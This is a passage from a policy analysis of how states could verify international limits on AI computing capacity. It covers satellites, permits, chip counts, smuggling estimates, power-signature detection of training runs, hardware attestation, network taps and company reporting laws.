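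A high, steady demand for power is not unique to AI either. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. This is probably too low because it misses many in China. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, and the largest can draw 500 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night.

Anyone can read permits where local authorities put them online, as many American ones do. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit, and the application lists the generators' number and capacity. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although at the largest AI sites it is increasingly lower. Applications can also include blueprints and the owner's name, but they describe what the company plans to build, which may change.

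Some of the best evidence comes from companies' statements to investors, such as Oracle's figure of 618 megawatts. An American executive who misleads investors about a data centre risks a lawsuit, so these statements deserve more trust than a press release about steel. But permits and investor calls are not meant to inform foreign governments, and a country could make them less informative without breaking a promise not to interfere with satellites.

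### How small a site could satellites find?

All of this is much easier when the site is already known. Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from the news, a company or a database before it looks at images. For example, after The New York Times alerted it to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, its analysts searched Madison County for buildings like Amazon's in Indiana. That search was much narrower than looking across a whole country for an unfamiliar design. The analysts sometimes find sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres while looking for a Meta one in Ohio.

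*How to Catch a GPU* rates the chances of finding a site by its size, assuming that nobody is trying to hide it. Its ratings depend largely on how unusual the cooling equipment looks and how many other electricity customers have a similar demand:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | By satellite | By electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large, outdoors | Reliable | Good, with other evidence |
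| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Reliable | Utility would notice, but mines and factories look similar |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Much harder | Resembles a large hospital or cold store |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Not feasible | Lost among millions of businesses |

The electricity ratings for the largest sites are partly inferred, since the paper's detailed analysis starts at 10,000 H100-equivalents. Photographs from drones or aircraft would be more detailed than satellite images, but they would show the same ordinary-looking equipment, and the host country would have to allow the flights. Seismic and acoustic sensors have to be close to a building, so they can help confirm a suspicion about a site but can't be used to search for unknown ones.

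A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it stands out because it needs so much cooling for its size. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3 per cent of smaller ones. Most of the smaller buildings with cooling towers presumably have small units on the roof, not tall rows of towers on the ground.

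The 10-megawatt boundary is based on one piece of research, as the paper acknowledges. Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). The sample evidently had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real boundary could be lower. Intelligence agencies may also do better than a researcher with public images.

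However, Clymer's result covers only whether a classifier can recognise a data centre in an image, and finding one also requires looking in the right place. This may explain why *How to Catch a GPU* calls satellites reliable above 10 megawatts, while the Federation of American Scientists' analyst doubts that they can find even much larger sites from scratch. Combining methods would help. If satellites had a 60 per cent chance of revealing a site and electricity records had an independent 50 per cent chance, the two together would have an 80 per cent chance.

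If an operator deliberately hides a data centre, the site has to be larger before others could be confident of noticing it. In that case, *How to Catch a GPU* can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although it considers 100,000 difficult to conceal. It gives no measurements to support these estimates and acknowledges that the uncertainty is large.

At the speed assumed in the earlier 90-day example, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to do 10^26 operations. A site of that size, which satellites could only just detect, could therefore complete a very large training run.

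### Counting the chips

Analysts can count chips instead of searching for the buildings that might house them. Epoch AI estimates how many chips companies have sold by dividing their reported revenue by estimated average prices. Its *Methodology* explains how it then allocates the chips to buyers to estimate who owns them. For example, Nvidia has said that a few very large customers account for roughly half its data-centre revenue, and analysts put Microsoft's share at about 21 per cent. Epoch AI checks such estimates against what the buyers say they have spent.

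A monitor can also check estimates of total chip sales against the supply of parts. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes calculating the memory and chip packaging needed for the estimated sales and comparing them with industry estimates of supply. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips use, so a large hidden source of chips would be difficult to supply.

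*How to Catch a GPU* uses Epoch AI's tally to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Of 20.2 million chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to "other" owners, which include dozens of smaller cloud companies, national projects and research laboratories, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

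The paper calls these units "chips", but they seem to be H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 it corrected an error that had inflated the "other" category by about 1 million H100-equivalents. That was around 5 per cent of the total, which is consistent with a total of about 20 million. If the paper used the uncorrected figures, its remainder is about 1 million too large.

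A hidden cluster cannot contain more chips than are missing from the count, which at first allows up to 4.5 million. According to the paper, investigators could probably trace most of those too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. The paper uses that figure, which is a judgement rather than a calculation, as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

A million H100-equivalents is about as many as Abilene has, so the chip count alone is not much of a limit. But a single cluster of that size would need about a gigawatt and would very probably be visible in satellite images. Satellite images are therefore more useful for limiting the size of any one hidden site, and the chip count for limiting the number of such sites. A million H100-equivalents would fill ten sites of 100,000 or a hundred of 10,000.

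A bigger problem is that Epoch AI's ownership figures do not show where the chips are. Epoch AI has traced 78 per cent of the world's AI compute to particular companies but located only about 46 per cent. Most of the unlocated compute presumably belongs to well-known companies and is in ordinary data centres that nobody has mapped yet. If one of those companies ran an undeclared site with its government's approval, all the chips there could be among the 15.7 million that Epoch AI has traced to owners.

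The paper assumes that each government makes its own companies obey, and explicitly leaves out how the United States and China would verify this about each other. Its limit of a million therefore works against smugglers and rogue companies, but not against a cheating state. Guarding against a cheating state would require owners to say where their chips are and somebody to check.

The limit will also loosen over time. If the world's stock of AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and the untraced share stays the same, a million untraced H100-equivalents would become 2.6 million after a year.

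### Customs records and smuggling

Customs records can show which countries the chips went to. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China made itself.

The exporting and importing countries both record each shipment, so their records can be compared. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled AI chips. To remove this kind of evidence, both countries would have to publish less or falsify their records in the same way. But such a gap can have innocent causes, and it does not show which building the servers went to.

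Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Most of these chips were first sold legally to other buyers. If the median is right, smuggling alone could account for most of the million that *How to Catch a GPU* predicts will remain untraced.

Customs records do not include chips that a country makes for itself. This matters less for now because Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026.

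### Whistleblowers and other human sources

A tailor's account helped the CIA find the enrichment plant near Tomsk, and people are still the best source on what sensors can't measure, such as who will use a building and what for. A large data centre needs builders, electricians, engineers and suppliers, any of whom might talk. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, of which five would protect whistleblowers and four would use interviews or intelligence work. According to the paper, smaller sites employ fewer people and so have fewer potential informants too.

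Suppliers may be easier to reach than employees. Baker and colleagues point out that a data centre contains many specialised components besides its chips, so suppliers' public statements or private documents could reveal an undeclared site. If a supplier is in another country, that country's government could require it to hand over the documents.

Human sources are much less useful for counting. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate rests partly on investigative reporting, including interviews, sale contracts and photographs of smuggled chips in China. The evidence leaves little doubt that smuggling was widespread, but the highest estimate of its size is more than five times the lowest.

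### Why China is harder to measure

Anyone, including China's government, can learn about American data centres from permits, utility announcements and investor calls. Outsiders can learn much less about data centres in China. In its comparison of national computing capacity, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower limits because public information about Chinese systems is patchy, and it leaves China out of its chart of planned sites. An agreement that relied on open evidence would therefore reveal more about American companies than Chinese ones.

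Satellites partly make up for this. Epoch AI concluded that the first building at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia was operating in June 2025 because coloured smears in a satellite image suggested that some of its cooling fans were spinning. In March 2026, images showed water vapour above that building's cooling towers but none above one where a crane was still at work. Local officials provided further evidence by announcing that another building had passed a completion check.

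It is harder to work out which chips a data centre contains. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that it uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips and that about 76 per cent of the rack space is full, the reported average for the area. Abilene's newer Nvidia chips do about 2.6 times as much computing per megawatt. If Horinger used those instead, the same power would support about 210,000 H100-equivalents. Smugglers have taken many Nvidia chips to China, where Horinger is, so an analyst couldn't dismiss the higher figure.

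Sometimes it is unclear even who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another site in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, whose chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Epoch AI says its median estimate of smuggled compute is about a third of China's AI compute, which implies that the country had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The two sites together would account for only about a tenth of that.

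Human sources can fill some of the gaps. In September 2026, TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. The whole project is meant to reach about a gigawatt. The sources said DeepSeek intends to use the chips to answer users' questions and has no current plans to train models on them. Satellites will eventually be able to check the size of the building, but not whether DeepSeek has started using the chips for training.

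## Can anyone tell from outside what a cluster is computing?

Training a model and serving users require the same buildings, chillers and substations, so an outsider can only tell them apart by something that depends on the computation itself. The most promising signal so far is how the cluster's electricity use varies over time.

### The rhythm of a training run

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then exchange results before any of them can start the next round. They draw more power while calculating than while exchanging, so the cluster's demand rises and falls with each round. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modelled these swings to study their effect on power grids. In their model, each round takes between 0.7 and 2 seconds, and power falls by about 30 per cent during the exchange. The power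 drawn by chips that serve users also varies, but requests arrive and finish at different times, so the chips' demand does not rise and fall in step.

Heat changes too slowly to reveal what a cluster is computing. Thermal images, such as the one SatVu (2025) released of the Rockdale Bitcoin mine, can show which equipment is active. But a satellite records a single moment as it passes, and roofs and cooling equipment can't warm up and cool down every second.

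Computing workloads can cause power swings that are measurable from outside a data centre. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes a year of recordings by Dominion, a utility that supplies many data centres in Virginia. The recordings showed power swinging about once every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first thought the grid was unstable, then found that computing workloads were causing the swings, although nobody seems to have confirmed which jobs the chips were running. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation named AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to cause such swings, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026).

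Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether one meter on a data centre's power supply could detect the rhythm. They used simulated recordings because they had none from a real site. The rhythm's frequency drifts as chips overheat or fall behind, so a simple search for one frequency fails. Their method splits five minutes of readings into 16-second pieces, measures how strong each frequency is in each piece, and looks for a strong frequency that shifts slowly from one piece to the next. It detected at least 96 per cent of the simulated training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

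The meter had to take at least two readings a second, because at one reading a second the detection rate fell to 33 per cent. Utilities have recorders that take 30 or 60 readings a second, but a foreign government would need the utility's data or permission to attach its own meter.

### Hiding the rhythm

Of the eight disguises that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, only one worked well: varying the amount of work in each round by a lot. Its best version hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the meter still detected 87 per cent of these runs, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent per run. The disguise also made training less efficient, requiring 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result in a test on a very small model. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

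A battery between the chips and the meter could disguise training better, because it could charge during each exchange and discharge during each calculation without slowing the work. Companies may install such equipment for innocent reasons. Southern Company, an American utility, limits a site's power swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies from 0.1 to 5 cycles a second. A training run on chips drawing 100 megawatts could swing by 30 megawatts, so the operator would probably have to smooth it. The remaining swing might still be large enough for a monitor to detect the training. In the simulations, halving the swing made little difference to the detection rate, but removing 90 per cent or more of it near the middle of the frequency range cut the rate to about half.

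A regular beat also doesn't prove that a site is training. Servers that process large batches of documents can produce one, and a chip's own power controls can too. On one Nvidia A100, those controls caused swings at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second, a range that includes the beat of 0.4 in Dominion's recordings. Kimpson and colleagues expect this effect to matter less in a large cluster, because the controls of different chips would not be synchronized.

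Cheerla notes that in grid recordings, a data centre doing less work can also look exactly like one that has switched to its own backup supply. A company that had promised to cut its computing could therefore appear to comply by switching to its generators.

### Readings from inside the building

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) measured real Nvidia chips from much closer, using readings the chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their software learned from labelled examples to recognise training. The readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could replace them with old ones unless the hardware prevented it.

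In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. Training stood out mainly because power dipped briefly when the chip updated the model's weights, a step that depends more on memory than on arithmetic. The hardest disguise to detect was updating only a small set of added weights while mixing in a lot of ordinary question-answering. The four disguises they tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

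In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the supply current of an H200 doing only permitted work, then had software flag anything that looked different. He gave the software no examples of AI training.

| Study | Position of the sensor | Data | Result | Result against disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | In the chip | 1,404 real runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% for the hardest cases |
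| Gargiulo and Kulp | On one chip's power cables | 930 real recordings | 97% accuracy | 48–88% for the hardest disguise, at least 98% with an extra test |
| Kimpson | On one chip's power cables | 23.4 hours of real recordings | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | Caught all 188 hidden episodes |
| Kimpson and colleagues | On the site's power supply | Simulated | At least 96% detection | 87% of the best-disguised runs caught within a day |

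All the measured results in the table come from inside the building, and the only result for a meter that could sit outside it is simulated. In the measured experiments, at most eight chips worked together. False alarms would be a problem in a large cluster. If each of 100,000 chips caused one every 8.8 hours, the monitor would receive about 11,000 an hour. It would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms from many chips at once, which a large training run should produce.

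Kimpson also found a way for the operator to cheat. The verifier has to record permitted work on the operator's own chip, and the operator could secretly train a model during the recording. The software used about 28 minutes of recordings to set how unusual a reading had to be to raise an alarm. Adding 90 seconds of training to them made the software miss one kind of hidden training completely. It still flagged ordinary training, so a quick test with a known training run would not have revealed the problem.

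### Training spread over several sites

A company could split a training run between data centres, which would make each one smaller and harder to find by satellite. Each site's power swings would be smaller too, but the sites would still have to keep time with each other. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, use this to detect them. Their method removes the slow daily changes in demand at each substation and calculates how closely the remaining changes match. For N substations with an average correlation of r, the index is

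S = (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

With three substations, it is 0.33 if their demand is unrelated and 0.8 if r is 0.7. The same calculation shows which substations contribute most.

The method worked on a simulated grid with three AI sites, but it uses one reading a second and assumes that each exchange between sites lasts 10 to 30 seconds. If the sites exchanged results every second, as chips in one building do in Ko and Zhu's model, the method would probably miss the pattern. It also needs data from the grid operator. None of these power methods would work well if the sites used a training technique that rarely made them wait for each other.

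Splitting a training run across sites, however, increases the network traffic visible from outside, because large amounts of training data then travel over outside links. When all the chips are in one building, the data they exchange stays there, and an outsider sees only the traffic to and from users. An intelligence agency might notice the extra volume from a split run, but encryption would hide the content, and companies also move large files between sites for other reasons.

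Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the links between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but only a slow one to everything else. The slow link could carry questions and answers but not the exchanges needed for a large training run. The verifier would not have to see the company's code, but someone would have to install the restriction and check that nobody had added another cable.

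### Location checks

Once installed, some devices could report from inside a data centre without further visits. The simplest would report where a chip is. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret digital key. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with the key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the distance is at most

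d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light. A reply within 4 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow down the area. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away but can't make it arrive early.

This location check proves that something holding the key was in a certain area at a certain time. If somebody extracted the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place. The check doesn't show what the chip is computing, and it can't find chips that lack the feature. The messages would use almost no computing power. The expense would be in protecting the key, either in newly designed chips or in a second processor next to existing ones. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that chips would need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on the check.

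### Attestation of workloads

A chip can also attest to what it is running. When the chip starts up, a protected part of it hashes the software and signs the result. A remote verifier compares the signed hash with the hash of software that both sides have approved. A match shows that the approved software was loaded, if the signing key is still secret and the chip has no hidden flaw. That software then has to keep a reliable record of the chip's work or refuse forbidden jobs.

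The newest AI chips already have a version of this called confidential computing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes how a company could supply a secret model and an evaluator could supply a secret test, and both would see only the result. It warns that current chips are probably not secure against every method a state could use. The company Lucid Computing is developing software that would give a yes-or-no answer about whether a chip is training a model, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models*.

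Experts disagree about whether rival states could ever rely on such verification hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Some existing chips might also have to be replaced, which would cost far more than the software.

### Network taps

A tap copies the data passing through a cable. Most longer links in AI data centres use glass fibre, so a tap can divert a little of the light without interrupting the signal. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, describes how a verifier could use this:

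1. The operator declares which models, data and code it is using.
2. Taps copy the traffic entering and leaving the machines.
3. A device records the time of each message and sends the verifier a signed hash of its contents. The operator keeps the message.
4. The verifier later asks about some of the messages and checks that they match the hashes and fit the declaration.

The hashes stop the operator from substituting a more innocent-looking message later, and the verifier doesn't receive the company's secrets. Taps on the cables at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the price of the data centre, or under $1 million for a $10 billion centre. Taps on the much busier links inside would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, or $20 million to $150 million, and would probably record only samples of the traffic.

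Network taps at the edge of a cluster resemble the permanent watch at missile factory gates under the INF Treaty. They could in principle be enough, since every instruction and result has to cross the boundary. But an operator could hide messages in the timing of ordinary traffic, or run a cable that bypassed the tap. Taps inside the cluster would make such evasion more difficult, though many of the shortest links there are copper, which is much harder to tap. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment, but in April 2026 Cankaya was still calling for a first demonstration in an AI data centre.

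### Re-running samples

A verifier can check declared work by repeating some of it. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes choosing random jobs from the taps' records. The operator loads the original model and data into a guarded computer with no outside connection. The computer repeats the job, compares the results and releases only the information both sides have agreed to disclose.

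The verifier doesn't have to repeat much. If a share f of the jobs are false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of an operator's reported results are false, re-running 300 of them at random gives a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. A re-run can differ slightly from an honest original, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Baker and colleagues say an operator might design data to pass a partial re-run, and they list detecting this as an unsolved problem. A British company, Amodo Design, is developing a re-running system, so the method is no longer purely theoretical.

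Re-running declared jobs confirms that they took place but can't reveal jobs that the operator left out. To find those, the verifier has to add up the declared work and compare it with everything the chips could have done. Power meters might help estimate the chips' total work, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that they are poor at this on their own. The energy used per operation depends on the number format and even on the values, so an operator could do the declared work efficiently and use the saved energy for undeclared work.

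In the worst case, according to a calculation based on measurements from A100 chips, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's normal capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work might use a faster number format. It fell to 5.9 per cent if the verifier could also re-run declared work and strictly limit how the chips operated. For the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example, that would still allow up to 4.6 × 10^25 hidden operations in 90 days, almost half of a 10^26 limit. These are upper bounds, and a real cheat would probably manage less.

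### Who would trust the devices?

The two governments would also have to trust whoever made the equipment. China rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. Free Times reports that China still cites this dispute as a reason to be sceptical of Western verification technology. The concern is reasonable, because if a chip regularly contacts a foreign server, somebody might also use that connection to switch it off. American officials would presumably be just as suspicious of reports from Huawei's chips.

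Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any use of verification equipment to enforce the rules. They also propose that both sides examine monitoring devices before installing them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together, where they could run the most sensitive checks.

Cankaya doubts that anyone can prove a rival's advanced chip has no hidden functions, so under his plan each side would rely on processors it made itself. The operator would receive a copy of everything the verifier's taps sent out, and could recalculate the hashes to check that no secrets were leaving. The two sides would need to trust only simple shared parts, such as the glass that splits the light, which inspectors could examine. The plan addresses the Chinese objection better than a tracking feature in an American chip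 would, but it would bring American equipment, and people to check it, into Chinese data centres.

### How much inspection would remain?

Almost all of these devices would still require visits, though fewer of them. Location checks come closest to avoiding visits, since a factory could build the feature into new chips. Somebody has to install taps and power probes, and all the devices need protection from tampering. A sealed meter can show that someone has opened it, but Cankaya thinks seals alone are unlikely to stop a capable state in the near future. His plan includes random inspections and continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre and which machines they touch. This could be more intrusive than New START, which allowed at most 18 short inspections a year.

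Baker and colleagues call their six methods layers, because each could in principle verify an agreement by itself and a cheat would have to defeat all of them. The last column is an inference from how each layer works:

| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness | What the host would have to allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Most detailed information | Suppliers may be untrustworthy; old chips may need replacing | Suitable chips and tamper checks |
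| Network taps | Can work with existing chips | Technical and security problems remain | Installation and guarding |
| Power meters and other sensors | Can work with existing chips | Needs separate trusted computers to analyse the data | Installation and guarding |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Safe ways for staff to report |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | People may lie successfully | Access to staff |
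| National intelligence | May need no cooperation | Hard for others to check | Nothing |

The main reports seem at first to disagree about whether verification is possible. Scher and Thiergart say it is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon. Harack, Trager and colleagues wrote in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that rules on computing in data centres were not yet verifiable but could be after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually become confident in verification, but that cheats could probably get around the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress.

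Much of the difference comes from which methods each report counts. Scher and Thiergart rely on inspectors to make up for missing technology, while Harack and colleagues describe a system that would use special hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had verified. Harack and colleagues expect satellites and other unilateral methods to show only the broad shape of a country's activities, such as its investment in chips and power. Scher worked on two of the reports, and Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI verification, worked on another pair, so their agreement that outside observation is not enough carries less weight than three independent findings would.

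The experiments of 2026 have made hardware monitoring more plausible, but they don't change that judgement. In June the US government still considered verification tools too immature to support a treaty, according to Free Times. If a government refused all access today, its rivals could not install a meter, a tap or a guarded computer. They would have to rely on intelligence, and might be unable to share the evidence without exposing its source.

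## How could states exchange reports on compute that companies own?

A foreign analyst who counts the chillers at a data centre can usually estimate its power to within a factor of about 1.4. If the host government also supplied a figure for the site, the analyst could compare the two. Washington and Moscow exchanged figures like this for their missile bases under New START. Each government's armed forces ran its bases, so it only had to ask its own officers. Companies own most AI chips, and they would have to tell a government what they have before it could report it.

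### Two steps, and what can go wrong

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains how the United States and China could notify each other of AI accidents. Each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents to it. The two would then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Reports on compute would follow the same route. Oracle, for example, would report its chips to the US government, which would add other companies' figures and send the total to Beijing.

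Baker and colleagues call the party that makes a claim the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. A government that passes on company reports plays both roles. The US government, for example, would be the verifier when Oracle reports to it and the prover when it reports to Beijing. As the prover, it may be vouching for numbers it has never checked.

Honest mistakes are likely at the first step. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. If both companies reported them, the American total would be about a million H100-equivalents too high, and correcting the mistake a year later would look like a cut of that size. If each company left the reporting to the other, the total would omit the chips. Using the same counting rule everywhere can also make errors worse. If ten companies of equal size each misstate their compute by 10 per cent, the national total will typically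 be wrong by only about 3 per cent if their errors are independent, but by the full 10 per cent if they all follow the same faulty rule.

Companies may also lie to their own governments. A Chinese company with smuggled Nvidia chips would have reason to, because an honest report could expose its suppliers to American prosecutors. If smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute, this could leave a large gap in China's reports. The Chinese government might not want to admit to those chips either. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips that companies already have.

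A government that passes companies' reports to other states could leave out military clusters, alter the companies' figures or tell a company what to report. If a satellite then found an undeclared site, the other states couldn't easily tell whether the company had deceived its government or the government had deceived them. The agreement would therefore have to hold the government responsible in either case.

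### What companies have to report already

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to requiring reports on training. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, which the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would reach in about three days. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that it will. It must also keep a record of the model's training compute, training time and energy use, and show it to the Commission's AI Office on request. These duties cover American and Chinese companies that put models on the European market, but may not cover a company that keeps a model for its own use.

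The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let a company estimate its training compute, as long as it believes the figure is accurate to within 30 per cent. That margin is usually small enough to decide whether a model is above the threshold, but it is much too loose for checking a cut, since a company could report a 20 per cent fall when its compute had not changed.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send summaries to the office of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The act doesn't require any of them to report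 how many chips they have or where the chips are.

No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills to change this have stalled in Congress, according to Lee and Hedlin's Project Syndicate article, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. One of these bills, the FRONTIER Act, would require companies to report critical incidents within 72 hours and to send the Commerce Department regular confidential reports covering the risks of using models inside the company, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*.

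American export controls deal with chips more directly. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will give such companies access to a "total processing performance" (TPP) of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers has a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s.

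Those chips would draw less than a megawatt, far too little for a satellite to find reliably. The rule counts linked data centres together to stop operators from staying below the threshold by splitting a job between sites. Suppliers should keep records of how a data centre checks its customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Operators don't need a licence for systems that recommend products or videos, but Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) notes that they have to report when they use this exception.

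Through the rule, the US government will learn a good deal about Chinese companies' computing in places like Malaysia. But the rule doesn't require American companies to report on chips they use at home, and Washington is unlikely to share what it learns with Beijing.

China regulates AI services more tightly, but its rules don't set a compute threshold either. The technology analyst Poe Zhao says in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that most duties depend on whether a company offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Such a company may have to file details of its service and pass a security assessment before launch, and regulators can inspect its training data and algorithms. The newer AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 covers safety checks during training, but only as guidance. A company training a model for its own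 use would presumably have little to report under the rules for public AI services.

Here is what each authority receives, and what another state could get from it:

| Rule | Main threshold | What the authority receives | What another state could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice of the model; training compute and energy use on request | The Commission's list of such models |
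| EU data-centre reporting | 500 kilowatts of IT power | Yearly energy use of each site | National totals |
| California's frontier AI act | 10^26 FLOP | Safety incidents and risk summaries | Published safety frameworks |
| US export rule | 12 million TPP | Licence applications and other reports | Very little |
| China's generative AI rules | A service for the public | Filings and security assessments | Names of registered services |

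The second row comes from the EU's energy-efficiency rules, which cover data centres of every kind except those for defence and civil protection. They are the only rules in the table that routinely produce energy figures for each site, but Europe has few of the largest training clusters. Malaysia may soon collect more useful data. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose both their AI chip imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

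Most of these laws require companies to report on models and accidents, but a foreign government checking a cut in computing capacity would want information about buildings and chips.

### A model declaration

Researchers have mostly proposed filling this gap with a register. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight sets of proposals, of which seven include a register of where chips are and five include reports on how companies use them. Scher and Thiergart describe a version in which owners tell a central regulator which chips they have and where, and update the entry with every sale. A second register would cover data centres, including those that could install AI chips but don't have any yet. They suggest a threshold of 1 megawatt, or about 1,000 H100s, which would cover thousands or tens of thousands of buildings.

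A government could draw on these registers for a declaration to other governments. It might contain five kinds of entry:

| Entry | Who knows it | What outsiders could check remotely | What would rest on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location and owner of every site above 1 MW | Data-centre owner | Whether a large listed building looks like a data centre | That no site is missing |
| Power capacity and monthly electricity use | Owner and utility | Capacity, roughly, from cooling equipment | Monthly use |
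| Chips at each site, by type and in H100-equivalents | Owner of the chips | The national total, roughly, against chip sales | The number in each building |
| Training runs above 10^25 FLOP, with site and dates | Developer | Whether the site had enough power for the run | The size of the run, and that there were no others |
| Planned closures, with dates | Owner | Whether the building cools down and crews remove the chillers | Where the chips went |

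The planned closures would be the easiest to check, much as the closure of a named reactor at Hanford was in 1964. The training runs would be the hardest, unless the host also allowed attestation devices or meters. The parties would also need to notify each other whenever a large batch of chips moved, or a company could close a site in Texas and set up the same chips in Ohio.

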